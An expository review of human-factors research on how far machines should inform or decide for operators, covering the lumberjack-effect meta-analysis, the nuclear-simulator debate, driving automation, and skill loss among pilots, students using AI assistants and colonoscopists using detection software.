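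Layton and colleagues proposed a tool much like this, which would hide or dim stretches of route with more turbulence than the pilot wanted. In their version the pilot sets the limit, so the filter is partly the pilot's own decision. Dimming is safer than hiding because a pilot can still notice a dimmed stretch and wonder why the computer dimmed it.

Even a correct highlight can do harm. In *Target Cuing in Visual Search*, Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1999) had people search for targets hidden in a landscape, some of them using a see-through display worn on the head. On some trials, the display marked where a target was. The marks helped people find the targets they were expecting, but made them more likely to miss unexpected ones. The marks did not tell people what to do, and they caused this problem even when they were correct. Similarly, a doctor whose screen highlights a falling blood pressure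 may respond to it correctly but miss a rash.

Some kinds of information are also hard to tell from advice. The sepsis prototype showed how often clinicians chose a particular plan for similar patients, which is information about past cases. But a tired doctor who reads that nine in ten clinicians gave more fluid will probably take it as a reason to do the same.

Defenders of information support can accept all of this, because their argument requires only that wrong information does less harm than a wrong recommendation. The air-defence and icing experiments support them on this, as does the targeting experiment at the higher level of reliability. The objection is a stronger challenge to the claim that people who receive only information make the decision themselves. If software chose which three facts the doctor saw, the doctor may be legally responsible for the treatment but only partly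 responsible in practice.

### Showing the raw data and the uncertainty

Defenders usually add that designers can reduce the steering by keeping the raw data on the screen, so that people can check what the machine has left out, and by showing how certain the machine is. The experiments are more encouraging about showing uncertainty than about relying on raw data.

In the flight-planning experiment, every pilot had access to the raw data. All ten pilots in the automatic group looked at the weather radar in case 3, and four still flew between the storms. Across the four cases, the groups mostly looked at similar information but came to different decisions. Some pilots studied the forecast map when they needed the current one, apparently without realising which they had open. Others opened the wind chart and couldn't interpret it. People need access to raw data, a reason to examine them, and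 the skill to understand them.

People can also check automated aids well under the right conditions. In the life-support study by Manzey and colleagues, the students knew that their aids could be wrong, and they looked at nearly all the readings they needed. But they had a short list of readings that would confirm each fault. The pilots could not have used such a list to find out whether a storm was going to move.

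In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter argued that people often know only how reliable a system is overall, which doesn't help them decide whether to follow it in a particular case. They tested a display that showed the system's confidence in its own performance and updated it continually. People who had the display were better at matching their trust to how well the system was doing than people who knew only its overall reliability.

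This remedy works only if the machine can detect when its recommendations are uncertain. The flight-planning program assumed the forecast was correct, so a confidence figure calculated from the same assumptions would probably have been high for the route between the storms. Displaying that figure would then have reassured pilots when they should have been wary. A warning based on different assumptions, such as one that appears whenever a route passes close to a growing storm, would have been more useful.

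Layton and colleagues suggested such a warning. They also suggested that the computer show the best route on each side of a storm and let the pilot choose. Comparing two routes should make pilots look at the weather around both. But the researchers cautioned that pilots might fixate on the routes shown and miss a better one the computer had not found.

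## Pooled results and the dispute over real control rooms

Most of these experiments were too small to settle much alone, and some gave conflicting results on whether automated decisions reduce awareness. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey published a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of separate studies, of 18 experiments that had each compared at least two degrees of automation. They wanted to test what they called the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. If it holds, a higher degree of automation improves routine performance but makes the consequences worse when the automation fails.

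### Turning experiments into ranks

A meta-analysis usually averages the effect sizes found in different studies, but few of the 18 papers reported them, so Onnasch and colleagues used ranks. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions once by degree of automation, with manual work at the bottom, and once by how well people performed. Two conditions tied on performance unless the difference between them was statistically significant. The researchers then used Kendall's tau to measure how well the two rankings agreed.

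Suppose an experiment compares three aids. Aid A names a fault, aid B also recommends a repair, and aid C also carries the repair out. That makes three pairs to compare: A with B, A with C, and B with C. A pair agrees if people do better with the more automated aid, and disagrees if they do worse. When there are no ties,

τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) ÷ all pairs

If people recover best after using A, next best after B and worst after C, all three pairs disagree and tau is −1. If they recover best after A, next best after C and worst after B, two pairs disagree and one agrees, so tau is −.33. If A and B tie and people do worse after C, two pairs disagree and none agree. The version of tau that allows for ties divides −2 by the square root of 3 × 2, because three pairs differ in automation and two in performance, which gives −.82.

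Onnasch and colleagues averaged the taus for each kind of outcome:

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +.51 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.29 |
| Subjective workload | 12 | −.24 |

All four averages are in the direction the lumberjack effect predicts, but only the first is secure. The results for return-to-manual performance and situation awareness were significant on one-sided tests, which count only evidence in the predicted direction. Neither would reach the usual 5% threshold on a two-sided test. As automation increased, situation awareness declined in five experiments, improved in two and showed no relationship in four. The workload results were just as mixed, with a fall in six experiments, a sharp rise in two and no relationship in four.

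Tau also doesn't measure the size of an effect. An aid that delays recovery by two seconds counts the same as one that delays it by two minutes, provided both differences are significant. The averages weight every experiment equally, so one with six participants counts as much as one with 56. Small experiments rarely produce significant differences, which leads to ties and pulls the averages towards zero. Onnasch and colleagues recognised that they might have underestimated some trends for this reason.

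### What the −.90 rests on

People who want to limit machines to information can draw the most support from six of the 18 experiments, in which the machine went from analysing information to choosing an action as automation increased. In these six, the average tau rose to +.68 for routine performance and fell to −.90 for return-to-manual performance. Onnasch and colleagues concluded that people become much more vulnerable to failures once a machine does some or all of the choosing for them.

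The value of −.90, a nearly perfect relationship, comes from only two of the six experiments, because the other four did not measure return-to-manual performance. Most of the six have come up already. The table below also lists Cummings and Mitchell, who had people supervise several drones, and Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, who ran the Berlin experiment in which students used a diagnosis aid or a repair aid after a night without sleep. A dash means that the experiment was not included in that average.

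| Experiment | Routine performance | Return-to-manual performance | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crocoll and Coury | +.71 | – | – |
| Cummings and Mitchell | 0 | – | 0 |
| Manzey and colleagues | +.91 | −.82 | −.71 |
| Reichenbach and colleagues | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Rovira and colleagues | +.84 | – | – |
| Sarter and Schroeder | +1 | – | – |

The two return-to-manual values average −.91, which matches the published figure to within rounding. The routine column averages +.74, a little above the published +.68. Both return-to-manual values come from the same research group, which used the same simulated life-support system and the same kind of engineering student in each experiment. If something about that task makes recovery unusually hard after heavy automation, both experiments would reflect it.

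A bigger problem is that neither experiment shows the damage starting at the boundary between informing and choosing. In the study by Manzey and colleagues, only the students with the repair aid did worse. The formula gives the study's tau of −.82 when people perform equally well after the diagnosis and recommendation aids and worse after the repair aid.

Reichenbach and colleagues didn't test a recommendation aid, so they couldn't separate the effect of automating the choice from the effect of automating the action. With two conditions, tau can only be −1, 0 or +1. The evidence that the repair aid's users did worse afterwards was borderline, but it entered the average as the strongest possible result.

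The −.90 is therefore better evidence against letting a machine carry out repairs than against letting it recommend them. It favours the strict design over the one that also automates the action, but we can infer very little from it about whether a doctor who reads "give this drug" will manage worse when the software stops.

These two experiments also account for much of the overall result. The other seven that measured return-to-manual performance average only −.17.

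Onnasch and colleagues' explanation, that choosing keeps people aware and so helps them recover, has a similar weakness. If it is right, situation awareness should drop especially sharply in the six experiments that cross the boundary. Three of them measured situation awareness, and their average is −.24, slightly weaker than the −.29 for all 11 experiments.

The individual studies in the same table offer better evidence for keeping decisions away from machines than the averages do. In three experiments by separate groups, Crocoll and Coury, Sarter and Schroeder, and Rovira and colleagues gave people wrong advice and found that wrong recommendations could do more harm than wrong information. Onnasch and colleagues left these results out of their average for return-to-manual performance because they defined it as performance after a complete breakdown. Two experiments, both from Berlin, support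 the concern about complete breakdowns, and they mostly implicate automated action.

### No safe middle

Endsley and Kiris had suggested that a medium level of automation gives the best balance, because it helps with routine work while keeping people involved. Onnasch and colleagues rejected this as a simple rule. In their results, each increase in automation seemed to bring some extra risk, and they found no threshold below which designers could improve routine performance without adding risk.

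They recommended instead that where recovery is a serious concern, people should stay at least partly involved in choosing and carrying out actions. The advice about carrying out actions fits the Berlin experiments well. The advice about choosing them is loose enough to let a machine recommend an action that the operator can refuse, so even this isn't a case for machines that only inform.

### Do students predict professionals?

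Onnasch and colleagues reported that the lumberjack effect did not differ between students and experts. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), disputed that the results apply to complex work at all. They singled out the four experiments whose participants weren't students. With more automation, routine performance was better in one, worse in another, and not detectably different in the other two.

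The published taus for routine performance average +.05 across the four experiments and +.66 across the 12 with students. Only one of the four measured return-to-manual performance, so the pooled evidence on professionals taking over from a failed machine comes from a single experiment. In it, Metzger and Parasuraman tested air traffic controllers and found no relationship (tau = 0).

Those zeros may be weak evidence of no effect. According to Endsley, one of the four experiments had six participants and another had three in each condition. With so few people, a large effect could easily fail to reach significance and be recorded as a tie. Endsley also noted that the trends in both experiments were in the expected direction.

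Jamieson and Skraaning also doubted that more data of this kind would help, because they suspected that the idea of ranking automation was flawed. In a process plant, protection systems, controllers and scripts all run at the same time, so assigning them a single level is guesswork. They cited airlines that had defined levels of automation for their pilots and then dropped the levels, because pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features on and off in different combinations. At a 2014 workshop on oil drilling, a software architect asked the engineers whether any of them found levels of automation useful, and none did.

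They were responding to an article by David Kaber, who had worked with Endsley on the experiment with the coloured boxes. Kaber agreed that individual experiments had produced inconsistent results, but still thought levels of automation were useful to designers and wanted researchers to define them more finely. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, also defended the approach, arguing that both simplifying and elaborating the trade-off model could meet some of Kaber's concerns. Thomas Sheridan, who had helped create the original ten-level scale, was less hopeful. In a comment quoted by EE World Online, he said a science of dividing work between people and machines might be unachievable, and he expected the design of large systems to remain mostly a matter of experience, art and trial and error.

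Kaber's point that levels are the best guide available has some force, since designers still have to decide something. But the best available guide may still be inaccurate. If the ranking predicts what students do after a morning's training but not what a control-room crew does, a plant designer who relies on it may give up useful automation without making the plant safer.

### A stuck valve in a nuclear simulator

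In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the lumberjack effect with licensed operators in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a nuclear plant's control room and models the plant behind it. Eight crews of three used a computerised procedure system, which helped them through the steps of a test. Each crew worked under four conditions, one manual and three with increasing automation.

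The scenario began with a test of the system that relieves excess pressure. Over about half an hour, the crew opened and closed 16 pilot valves and checked that the main relief valves closed properly. One relief valve stuck open, and the correct response was to shut a second valve that could block it. A disturbance then made the plant depend on the relief system. Later the reactor shut down automatically and the relief system came into use again, so a crew that hadn't dealt with the stuck valve faced a rapid fall in temperature and a loss of coolant. The scenario had four versions, with different valves and disturbances.

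Automation had no significant effect on crews' performance after the valve failed or on their workload. Their measured situation awareness improved as automation increased, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts, and the degree of automation accounted for about 30% of the variation in the scores. But operators reported worse cooperation with the automation, and more trouble with being out of the loop, when it did more.

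Tao found a different pattern in another nuclear task, comparing emergency procedures on paper, in electronic form and in a more automated computer-based form. Operators performed better and had a lower workload with more automation, but their situation awareness fell. So even within nuclear power, automation doesn't always change awareness in the same direction.

### Had the automation failed?

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues argued in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020) that Jamieson and Skraaning had tested the wrong kind of failure. (DOA stands for degree of automation.) The valve had broken while the procedure system still worked. A working procedure system might well help a crew manage a broken valve, and more of that help might be better. They argued that a proper test would have made the procedure system stop or suggest wrong steps.

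Jamieson and Skraaning had made the classification harder themselves. Their 2018 article listed what appears to be the same experiment under routine performance, but their 2020 paper treated the crews' response to the valve as performance under failure. Wickens and colleagues also objected that the 2020 study did not measure routine performance separately, so it couldn't show a trade-off between routine performance and performance under failure.

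However, the stuck valve did stop the automation, because the plant was not in the state that the procedure system's next step required. Endsley, who agreed with most of the other criticisms, thought this was representative of many real automation failures. Operators often have to take over because a situation arises that the automation can't handle, even though its software is working as written. The experiment is relevant to failures of that kind, but it doesn't show how crews would cope with a procedure system that gave them the wrong step without any sign of a problem.

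The experiment may also not test the limit on decision automation. A printed procedure already tells operators what to do next, so moving it to a computer probably changes who checks and carries out the steps more than who chooses them. If crews in every condition were following prescribed steps until the valve stuck, similar recovery across conditions doesn't show what happens when a machine makes a choice that people used to make.

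### Measuring awareness in a working crew

The improvement in situation awareness drew the sharpest criticism. After each scenario, Jamieson and Skraaning had asked operators to rate the importance of eight process parameters, and had scored whether the ratings agreed with those of experts. Wickens and colleagues replied that an operator can know that the position of a valve matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Endsley added that crews may have worked out what happened by the end of a scenario, so a question asked then can't detect confusion earlier in the scenario.

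Jamieson and Skraaning defended the timing because they worried that freezing the simulation to ask questions would disrupt a crew's work. They also argued that the stuck valve kept causing trouble, so operators had to keep it in mind throughout and were not just recalling an isolated event.

They also had a fair complaint about double standards. Onnasch and colleagues had counted automation-bias errors as signs of lost awareness, but people can make those errors for other reasons. For example, an operator may see a reading but trust the machine too much to act on it. Anyone who rejects the nuclear result because its measure was indirect should also put less weight on the pooled −.29.

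The operators' ratings suggest that they understood which parts of the plant mattered. That is one part of situation awareness, perhaps the part a procedure display supports best. The ratings don't show that crews with more automation knew the current state of those parts, which they would need to know when taking over.

### How much eight crews can rule out

Wickens and colleagues also questioned whether eight crews were enough to find a difference in performance. A rough calculation supports the worry. If researchers compare two conditions using eight crews, and the true average difference equals one standard deviation of the differences between crews, they will miss it about a third of the time, and they will usually miss smaller effects.

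In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning added comparable data from two more scenarios and again found no significant effect on response time (p = .78) or task performance (p = .70). They put the larger analysis's statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect, at 94%. Power depends on how big an effect the researchers assume, so the analysis makes a large effect unlikely but a small one still possible. A range of plausible effects, such as a delay of no more than ten seconds, would be more useful to a designer.

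Wickens and colleagues thought the operators' opinions deserved more weight, since the questions had asked directly about being out of the loop. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that the operators might have disliked automation that was new to them. Either could be true. Experienced operators may notice a risk that a study of eight crews is too small to demonstrate, but people also often distrust unfamiliar equipment that works well.

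Endsley also argued more broadly that the lumberjack effect concerns probabilities. More automation makes problems more likely, and how much more depends on competing tasks, training, and how clearly the display shows what the machine is doing. The nuclear crews may have had good displays and no separate task to distract them. Jamieson and Skraaning disputed that the crews were free of distraction, because problems in the plant had piled up while they worked. They also argued that the model predicts an effect of automation in general, and that its supporters can't defend it by listing conditions after the effect fails to appear.

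Endsley's version is more plausible, but it makes the pooled results less useful to designers. If the harm depends heavily on displays, training and other work, a plant manager can't use an average tau from student experiments to estimate the harm in a particular control room. The manager would have to test the actual system with the people who will run it.

The two sides ended up closer than their language suggests. Wickens and colleagues accepted that the 2014 analysis did not include real operators in complex settings, and called the question open. Jamieson and Skraaning wanted researchers to tell designers that realistic experiments have so far shown no reliable pattern. Neither statement would justify a firm rule that machines in control rooms must only provide information, or an assurance that crews will recover just as well whatever the machine does.

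### Larger numbers from driving

Research on cars has far more participants. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, pooled 41 studies (19 on real roads and 22 in simulators) with a total of 1,482 participants. The studies compared manual driving with partial automation, in which the car controls both steering and speed while the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. Vasta and Biondi could use effect sizes instead of reducing each study to ranks.

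The pooled results showed no significant difference in drivers' mental workload, although the studies had measured it in several ways, including brain activity, heart rate, reaction times and drivers' own ratings. With the automation on, drivers were more likely to look away from the road and to do other things, such as use a phone.

This result supports one part of the lumberjack account. Attention drifted away from the automated task, as theories of complacency predict, and it did so in people doing a familiar everyday activity. But automation did not make the work measurably easier, which complicates another part of the account. Drivers may have found supervision tiring, or filled the time they gained with something else. Designers who automate steering so that drivers can pay more attention to hazards can't assume that drivers will do so.

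Vasta and Biondi excluded studies that looked only at how drivers take back control, so their results don't show whether the drivers who looked away were also worse at it. Among earlier meta-analyses, Weaver and DeLucia (2018) and Zhang and colleagues (2019) concentrated on these handovers, and Shahini and Zahabi (2022) covered both handovers and workload.

None of this tests the boundary that Onnasch and colleagues proposed. A car that steers itself chooses and acts from moment to moment, so comparing it with manual driving crosses every boundary at once. A closer test would compare a car that warns of a hazard with one that also indicates which way to steer, and then disable both aids. Pooling such experiments would help only if researchers measured recovery in all of them, and not all of the six experiments of 2014 included that measure.

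The same comparison is missing for generative AI. *GenAI as Complete Cognitive Automation for Untrained Users at Population Scale* (2026) points out that generative AI can automate all four functions at once, for users with no training in supervising it. The commentary leaves open whether the lumberjack effect persists, grows or changes under those conditions, because researchers established it with trained operators doing bounded tasks. In most of the pooled experiments, those operators were students who had learned the task for the study.

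## Does skill fade when a machine helps?

To study skill loss, researchers have to test people without the machine after weeks, months or years of using it. Some run trials in which volunteers use an aid for a time and then work without it. Others test experienced professionals in a simulator with their usual equipment switched off, or compare hospital records from before and after a machine came into use.

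Trials give the best evidence of whether a machine's help causes skill to fade, but the volunteers are usually beginners rather than professionals with real skills. When researchers do study professionals, they seldom know how good they were before they had the machine. Hospital records can follow skilled people over time, but the patients may change over the same period.

Most evidence on lasting skill loss concerns machines that mainly handle information, so we can learn more from it about the risks of information support than about the risks of decision automation.

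### Flight planning with a slide rule

Before flying a small aircraft, a pilot works out the heading, ground speed, time and fuel for each part of the route. Pilots can do this on a circular slide rule called an E6-B or leave it to a computer. In *An Evaluation of Cognitive Skill Degradation in Information Automation* (2016), Volz, Yang and colleagues reported an experiment on what happens to the slide-rule skill when a computer does the calculating. In a later thesis, *Cognitive skill degradation*, Volz also set out to identify the mental skills that flight planning requires.

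The participants were students who had never planned a flight. The experimenters trained them on the slide rule until they got every answer in a practice test right, then called them back every two weeks for five sessions of six questions each. Everyone used the slide rule in the first and last sessions. In the middle three sessions, one group kept using it, another used a tablet that did the calculations, and a third alternated between the two. Nobody learned whether their answers were right. Of the 59 students who started, 46 finished.

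| Group | Students | Correct in first session | Correct in last session | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slide rule throughout | 18 | 70% | 50% | −20 |
| Alternating | 12 | 83% | 47% | −36 |
| Tablet in between | 16 | 77% | 37% | −40 |

Every group's scores fell, but the tablet group's fell significantly further than the slide-rule group's. Only the tablet group found the last session harder work than the first.

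The tablet only calculated figures for a route given in the question, so it was information support even in the strict sense. The result therefore counts against the assumption that people keep their skills as long as machines only give them information. At most, information support protects the skill of choosing, which this experiment did not test.

If pilots forget how to do arithmetic that a computer does reliably, the loss may not matter much in itself, but it could make them worse at noticing a wrong answer. Six pilots whom Volz interviewed thought that people needed to learn the calculations by hand first, to know what a plausible answer looks like. A pilot with that sense can spot a fuel figure that is wrong because someone mistyped a distance. The experiment did not test whether losing the arithmetic weakens this check, since the students never had to catch a computer's mistake.

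The experiment also had no group that stayed away for eight weeks. The slide-rule group went two weeks before using the slide rule again, the alternating group four and the tablet group eight, and scores dropped more after longer gaps. So the tablet group's skill may have faded only from lack of practice. That would still matter to an employer, because a pilot who plans flights by computer every day could be as rusty at doing it by hand as one back from two months' leave.

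Other evidence on calculating aids is more reassuring. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites two meta-analyses, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which pupils who used calculators got better at mathematics. Those pupils presumably still had lessons and a teacher who corrected them, while the students in the flight-planning experiment had neither after the first day.

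### Assistants that give the answer when asked

Newer trials have tested people after they worked with a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026), 704 adults in the United Kingdom practised fraction arithmetic on ten problems, saw the correct solution after each, and then took a six-question test without help. A control group practised without an assistant. Everyone else could consult one that explained how to approach a problem but gave the complete answer only on request.

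People who had only the assistant got 62% of the test questions right, compared with 65% in the control group. The difference was not statistically significant, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a substantial loss.

Some participants also received metacognitive feedback, Maier and colleagues' term for feedback that helps people monitor their own thinking. After each problem, a short message described how they had used the assistant and what that meant for their practice. It also suggested something to notice about their own understanding, but did not tell them to ask for less help. People who got the feedback asked for fewer complete answers, and their odds of getting a test question right were about 1.5 times those of people with an assistant but no feedback.

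Both effects are uncertain. Maier and colleagues had predicted their direction and used one-sided tests, and neither effect would quite reach the usual 5% threshold on a two-sided test. The group that got feedback alone scored 67%, about the same as people who had practised without an assistant. So the feedback may have prevented a loss of skill, but there is little sign that it helped more than ordinary practice.

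Other experiments found clearer harm. Maier and colleagues describe one in which Bastani and colleagues let high-school students practise mathematics with unrestricted ChatGPT. These students did better during practice than students without it, then did worse in an exam without help, and they did not notice the decline. A version that held back full solutions prevented the loss. Liu and colleagues also found lower scores after people practised reading comprehension and fraction problems with an assistant.

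The results may differ because people used the assistants differently. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, 61% of people said they had used the assistant mainly to get answers. In the study by Maier and colleagues, fewer than 40% of the people given an assistant without feedback or rewards ever asked it for a complete answer.

A hint on how to approach a problem resembles information support, and a finished answer resembles a recommendation, so these trials seem to favour information support. In the experiment by Maier and colleagues, people who asked for more complete answers also did worse on the test. But people who are bad at fractions have more reason to ask for answers, and the analysis adjusted for people's stated confidence, which is only a rough guide to ability.

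Most of these trials involve people who are still learning. They show how someone might fail to acquire a skill, as Bainbridge feared later generations of operators would, but not how an expert might lose one.

### Airline pilots without their computers

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 highly experienced airline pilots, who had flown an average of almost 18,000 hours, including 623 in the previous year. Over about five hours in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, the researchers switched off different parts of the automation. A second pilot helped with routine tasks on request but did not point out problems.

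The pilots' hand-flying was mostly good. With the autopilot off, and without the display that shows which way to move the controls, they strayed off course only once in 48 attempts on the way to the airport. They did worse when they had to abandon a landing and climb away, missing 12 of 32 assigned speeds by more than ten knots, compared with 2 of 32 when they had the display and the automatic throttle. Any pilot would find the task harder without that equipment, so lost skill may not explain the whole difference. Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised with all of this equipment off.

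The researchers also took away the flight management computer, which tracks the aircraft's position, shows the route on a map, and moves on to the next part of the route by itself. The pilots had to navigate by radio beacons instead, which all had once learned to do but none still practised. Nearly all could tune in a beacon and fly to it, so they had not forgotten how the equipment worked. But seven misjudged the point for abandoning the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Four failed to begin a descent to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart. Only one pilot made no serious mistake.

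In the last part of the test, instruments failed after the researchers had secretly disabled the warnings. The table shows how many of the 16 pilots did each thing.

| What the pilot did | Altimeter lagged | Heading indicator was wrong | All airspeed readings were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said that something was wrong | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| Compared other instruments | 11 | 10 | 15 |
| Identified the problem | 13 | 9 | 15 |
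| Left the assigned altitude or heading, or came close to a stall | 12 | 6 | 15 |

Almost all the pilots noticed each fault, but many did not handle it well. All five pilots who failed to check the other altimeters flew to the wrong altitude. When the airspeed readings failed, half the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times before they resolved the problem.

This is nearly the reverse of the life-support experiment by Manzey and colleagues, where students who had used the repair aid could still diagnose faults but fell behind at manual control. But the students had learned manual control only the day before, while the pilots had learned to fly by hand thoroughly, long before the test. Casner and colleagues cite a 1971 study of pilots who had stopped flying for four months. They could still control the aircraft surprisingly well, but they had become much worse at remembering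 procedures and recognising abnormal situations. Designers should therefore be careful about using experiments on beginners to predict which skills an expert will lose.

The pilots had the most trouble with information tasks that automation usually does for them, such as keeping track of position and detecting faults. The cockpit systems do more than provide information, since the navigation computer also changes course by itself and the warning system can recommend remedies. But the results don't suggest that pilots stay good at analysing a situation when a machine normally does it for them.

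The results also don't prove that automation caused the mistakes. Casner and colleagues had no record of how well these pilots had navigated 20 years earlier, and no comparison group of pilots who had spent their careers without the computers. Some pilots may never have been good at working out why two instruments disagree.

### Colonoscopies on days without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the large bowel, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancer.

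At the end of 2021, four Polish colonoscopy centres introduced AI software that marks suspicious spots on the screen. Because they were taking part in a trial, they used it on some days and not on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before and after the software arrived. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 patients to 22.4% of 648. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had more than 27 years of experience on average.

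This software is much closer to information support than to decision automation. It draws attention to a spot, and the doctor decides whether the spot is a growth and what to do about it. If the software harmed the doctors' skill, it did so by taking over part of the search. In an earlier experiment by Troya and colleagues, doctors moved their eyes less when similar software was on, which makes this explanation plausible.

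Margondai and colleagues point out that the study covered only 19 doctors, that it did not record how long they spent looking, and that the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection. They also find a real loss of skill hard to reconcile with the fact that neither the number of adenomas found per examination nor the detection of advanced adenomas fell significantly.

The argument from the number of adenomas is weaker than it sounds. The average fell by about 20%, from 0.54 to 0.43 per examination. That is almost the same proportion as the fall in the detection rate, but the count varies more from patient to patient, so a drop of that size is harder to distinguish from chance. The number of advanced adenomas stayed level. They were rare enough that the study could have missed a considerable change, but there is no sign that doctors overlooked more of the most dangerous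 growths.

The change in patients is a more serious problem. The later group included more men, who have more adenomas, but it was also slightly younger. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were 31% lower, but they could not adjust for every difference between the groups. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more people from the waiting list, and the number of diagnostic examinations nearly doubled. More than a third of the patients had no recorded reason for their examination.

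The results from the days with AI could support either side. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those patients, which is still below the rate before the software was introduced. The rate would have fallen on days with and without AI if the new patients had fewer adenomas, but it could also have fallen on both if the doctors were searching less carefully and the software only partly made up for it.

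A few doctors also account for much of the drop. The detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 male doctors. If both groups had kept their earlier rates, about two-thirds of the additional detections would have come from the women. Rates also fell most at the centres where they had started highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that unusually high rates tend to drop back towards the average even when nothing else changes.

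Two of the researchers at first told GI & Hepatology News, in an article on The Hospitalist's website, that the drop "points to a genuine change in behavior." Later, replying to letters in the journal, Budzyń and two colleagues described the study as a way of generating hypotheses and said the field needed better trials to determine whether the effect was real. In one of those letters, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggested that doctors might be redirecting their effort rather than losing ability. When software helps detect growths, a doctor can concentrate on exposing the whole surface of the bowel. They argued that this becomes unsafe if hospitals don't preserve the skills doctors need when the software is missing or wrong.

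Even if the fall was real, it may not have been a lasting loss of skill. Doctors with decades of experience are unlikely to forget within three months what an adenoma looks like, especially when they still do nearly half their examinations without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had become less motivated and focused when the software was off. That would be closer to complacency carried over from one day to the next, and might disappear if they stopped using the software.

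### After the software was gone

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested what happens after doctors stop using AI. Thirteen Norwegian doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The main measure was the share of examinations in which the doctor found a growth at least five millimetres across.

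| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more while they had the software. After it was gone, neither group differed significantly from its own starting level.

For the experienced doctors, the plausible range runs from a 24% reduction in the odds of finding a growth to a 12% increase. A lasting loss as large as the Polish drop of 31% is unlikely in this group, though the two studies did not count the same growths. But the software had not helped these doctors, and they may have paid little attention to it and so had no reason to become dependent on it.

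The less experienced doctors had several more months of practice by the last phase, so ordinary learning could have hidden some harm from the software. Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline after the software arrived, and they point out that this study has the same weakness.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right. Budzyń and colleagues tested doctors who were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so any loss of skill may be temporary. But the studies also used different software, patients and measures, and any of these could explain the different results. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so this is not simply a dispute between rival groups.

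Research on doctors is still limited. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, appraised nine main studies of AI and doctors' diagnostic performance. Only the Polish study tested doctors' unaided skill after they had become used to AI, and Sánchez treats its result as a signal rather than a demonstrated effect.

### Practice, feedback and other remedies

The obvious remedy is to do the task without the machine from time to time, but how often is unclear. In the flight-planning experiment, the students who used the slide rule every two weeks got worse between the first two sessions and then stayed about the same. The alternating group used it every four weeks. That group finished with nearly the same score as the slide-rule group, which favours alternating, but it had started higher, and its score fell almost as far as the tablet group's. The alternating group had only 12 students, too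 few to show whether alternating worked.

The Polish doctors were already alternating between working with and without the software. After it arrived, they did 648 of their 1,382 examinations without it, and if the fall in detection was real, this much unaided work did not prevent it. A doctor used to waiting for the software's marks may search less carefully on days without it. Longer periods without AI might break the habit better than single days. The Norwegian results are compatible with this but can't confirm it, because Pedersen and colleagues did not measure unaided detection during the period when the doctors were using the software.

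People also need to practise the skills that fade. Eleven of the 16 airline pilots said that they sometimes flew with the autopilot off but kept the display that showed them how to move the controls. This exercises manual flying skills, which had held up well anyway, but gives little practice in navigation or diagnosis. According to Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots' Performance* (2014), some airlines encourage pilots to switch off the autopilot and other automation occasionally. The simulator evidence suggests that switching off the navigation computer's map would do more for the skills that had declined most.

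Rehearsing a few standard failures may not be enough either. Pilots who said they sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings in regular training handled the three failures no better than other pilots. Casner and colleagues suggest that this training covered only familiar faults. If so, instructors should vary the faults and not announce them. Casner and colleagues also think that programs on an ordinary computer could maintain these skills, so much of the practice would not need an aircraft or an expensive simulator.

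Pilots might instead keep their skills by following closely what the automation does. Casner and colleagues asked 16 pilots in a simulator what they were thinking about, roughly every two minutes. Those whose minds wandered more made more mistakes when they navigated without the computer (a correlation of .56). With so few pilots, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about .1 to .8. Something else, such as tiredness, may have caused both the mind-wandering and the mistakes. The researchers were also unsure whether people can get much better at watching a system that seldom fails.

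A more modest habit would be to estimate the answer before looking at the machine's. The pilots Volz interviewed preferred to work out a rough figure themselves and let a computer do the exact calculation. This takes little time, and it gives them some practice on every flight and a way to catch gross errors. Similarly, people who had to decide before seeing an AI's suggestion were less likely to follow bad advice. But nobody in the flight-planning experiment tried estimating first, so the habit's effect on skill over several months is unknown.

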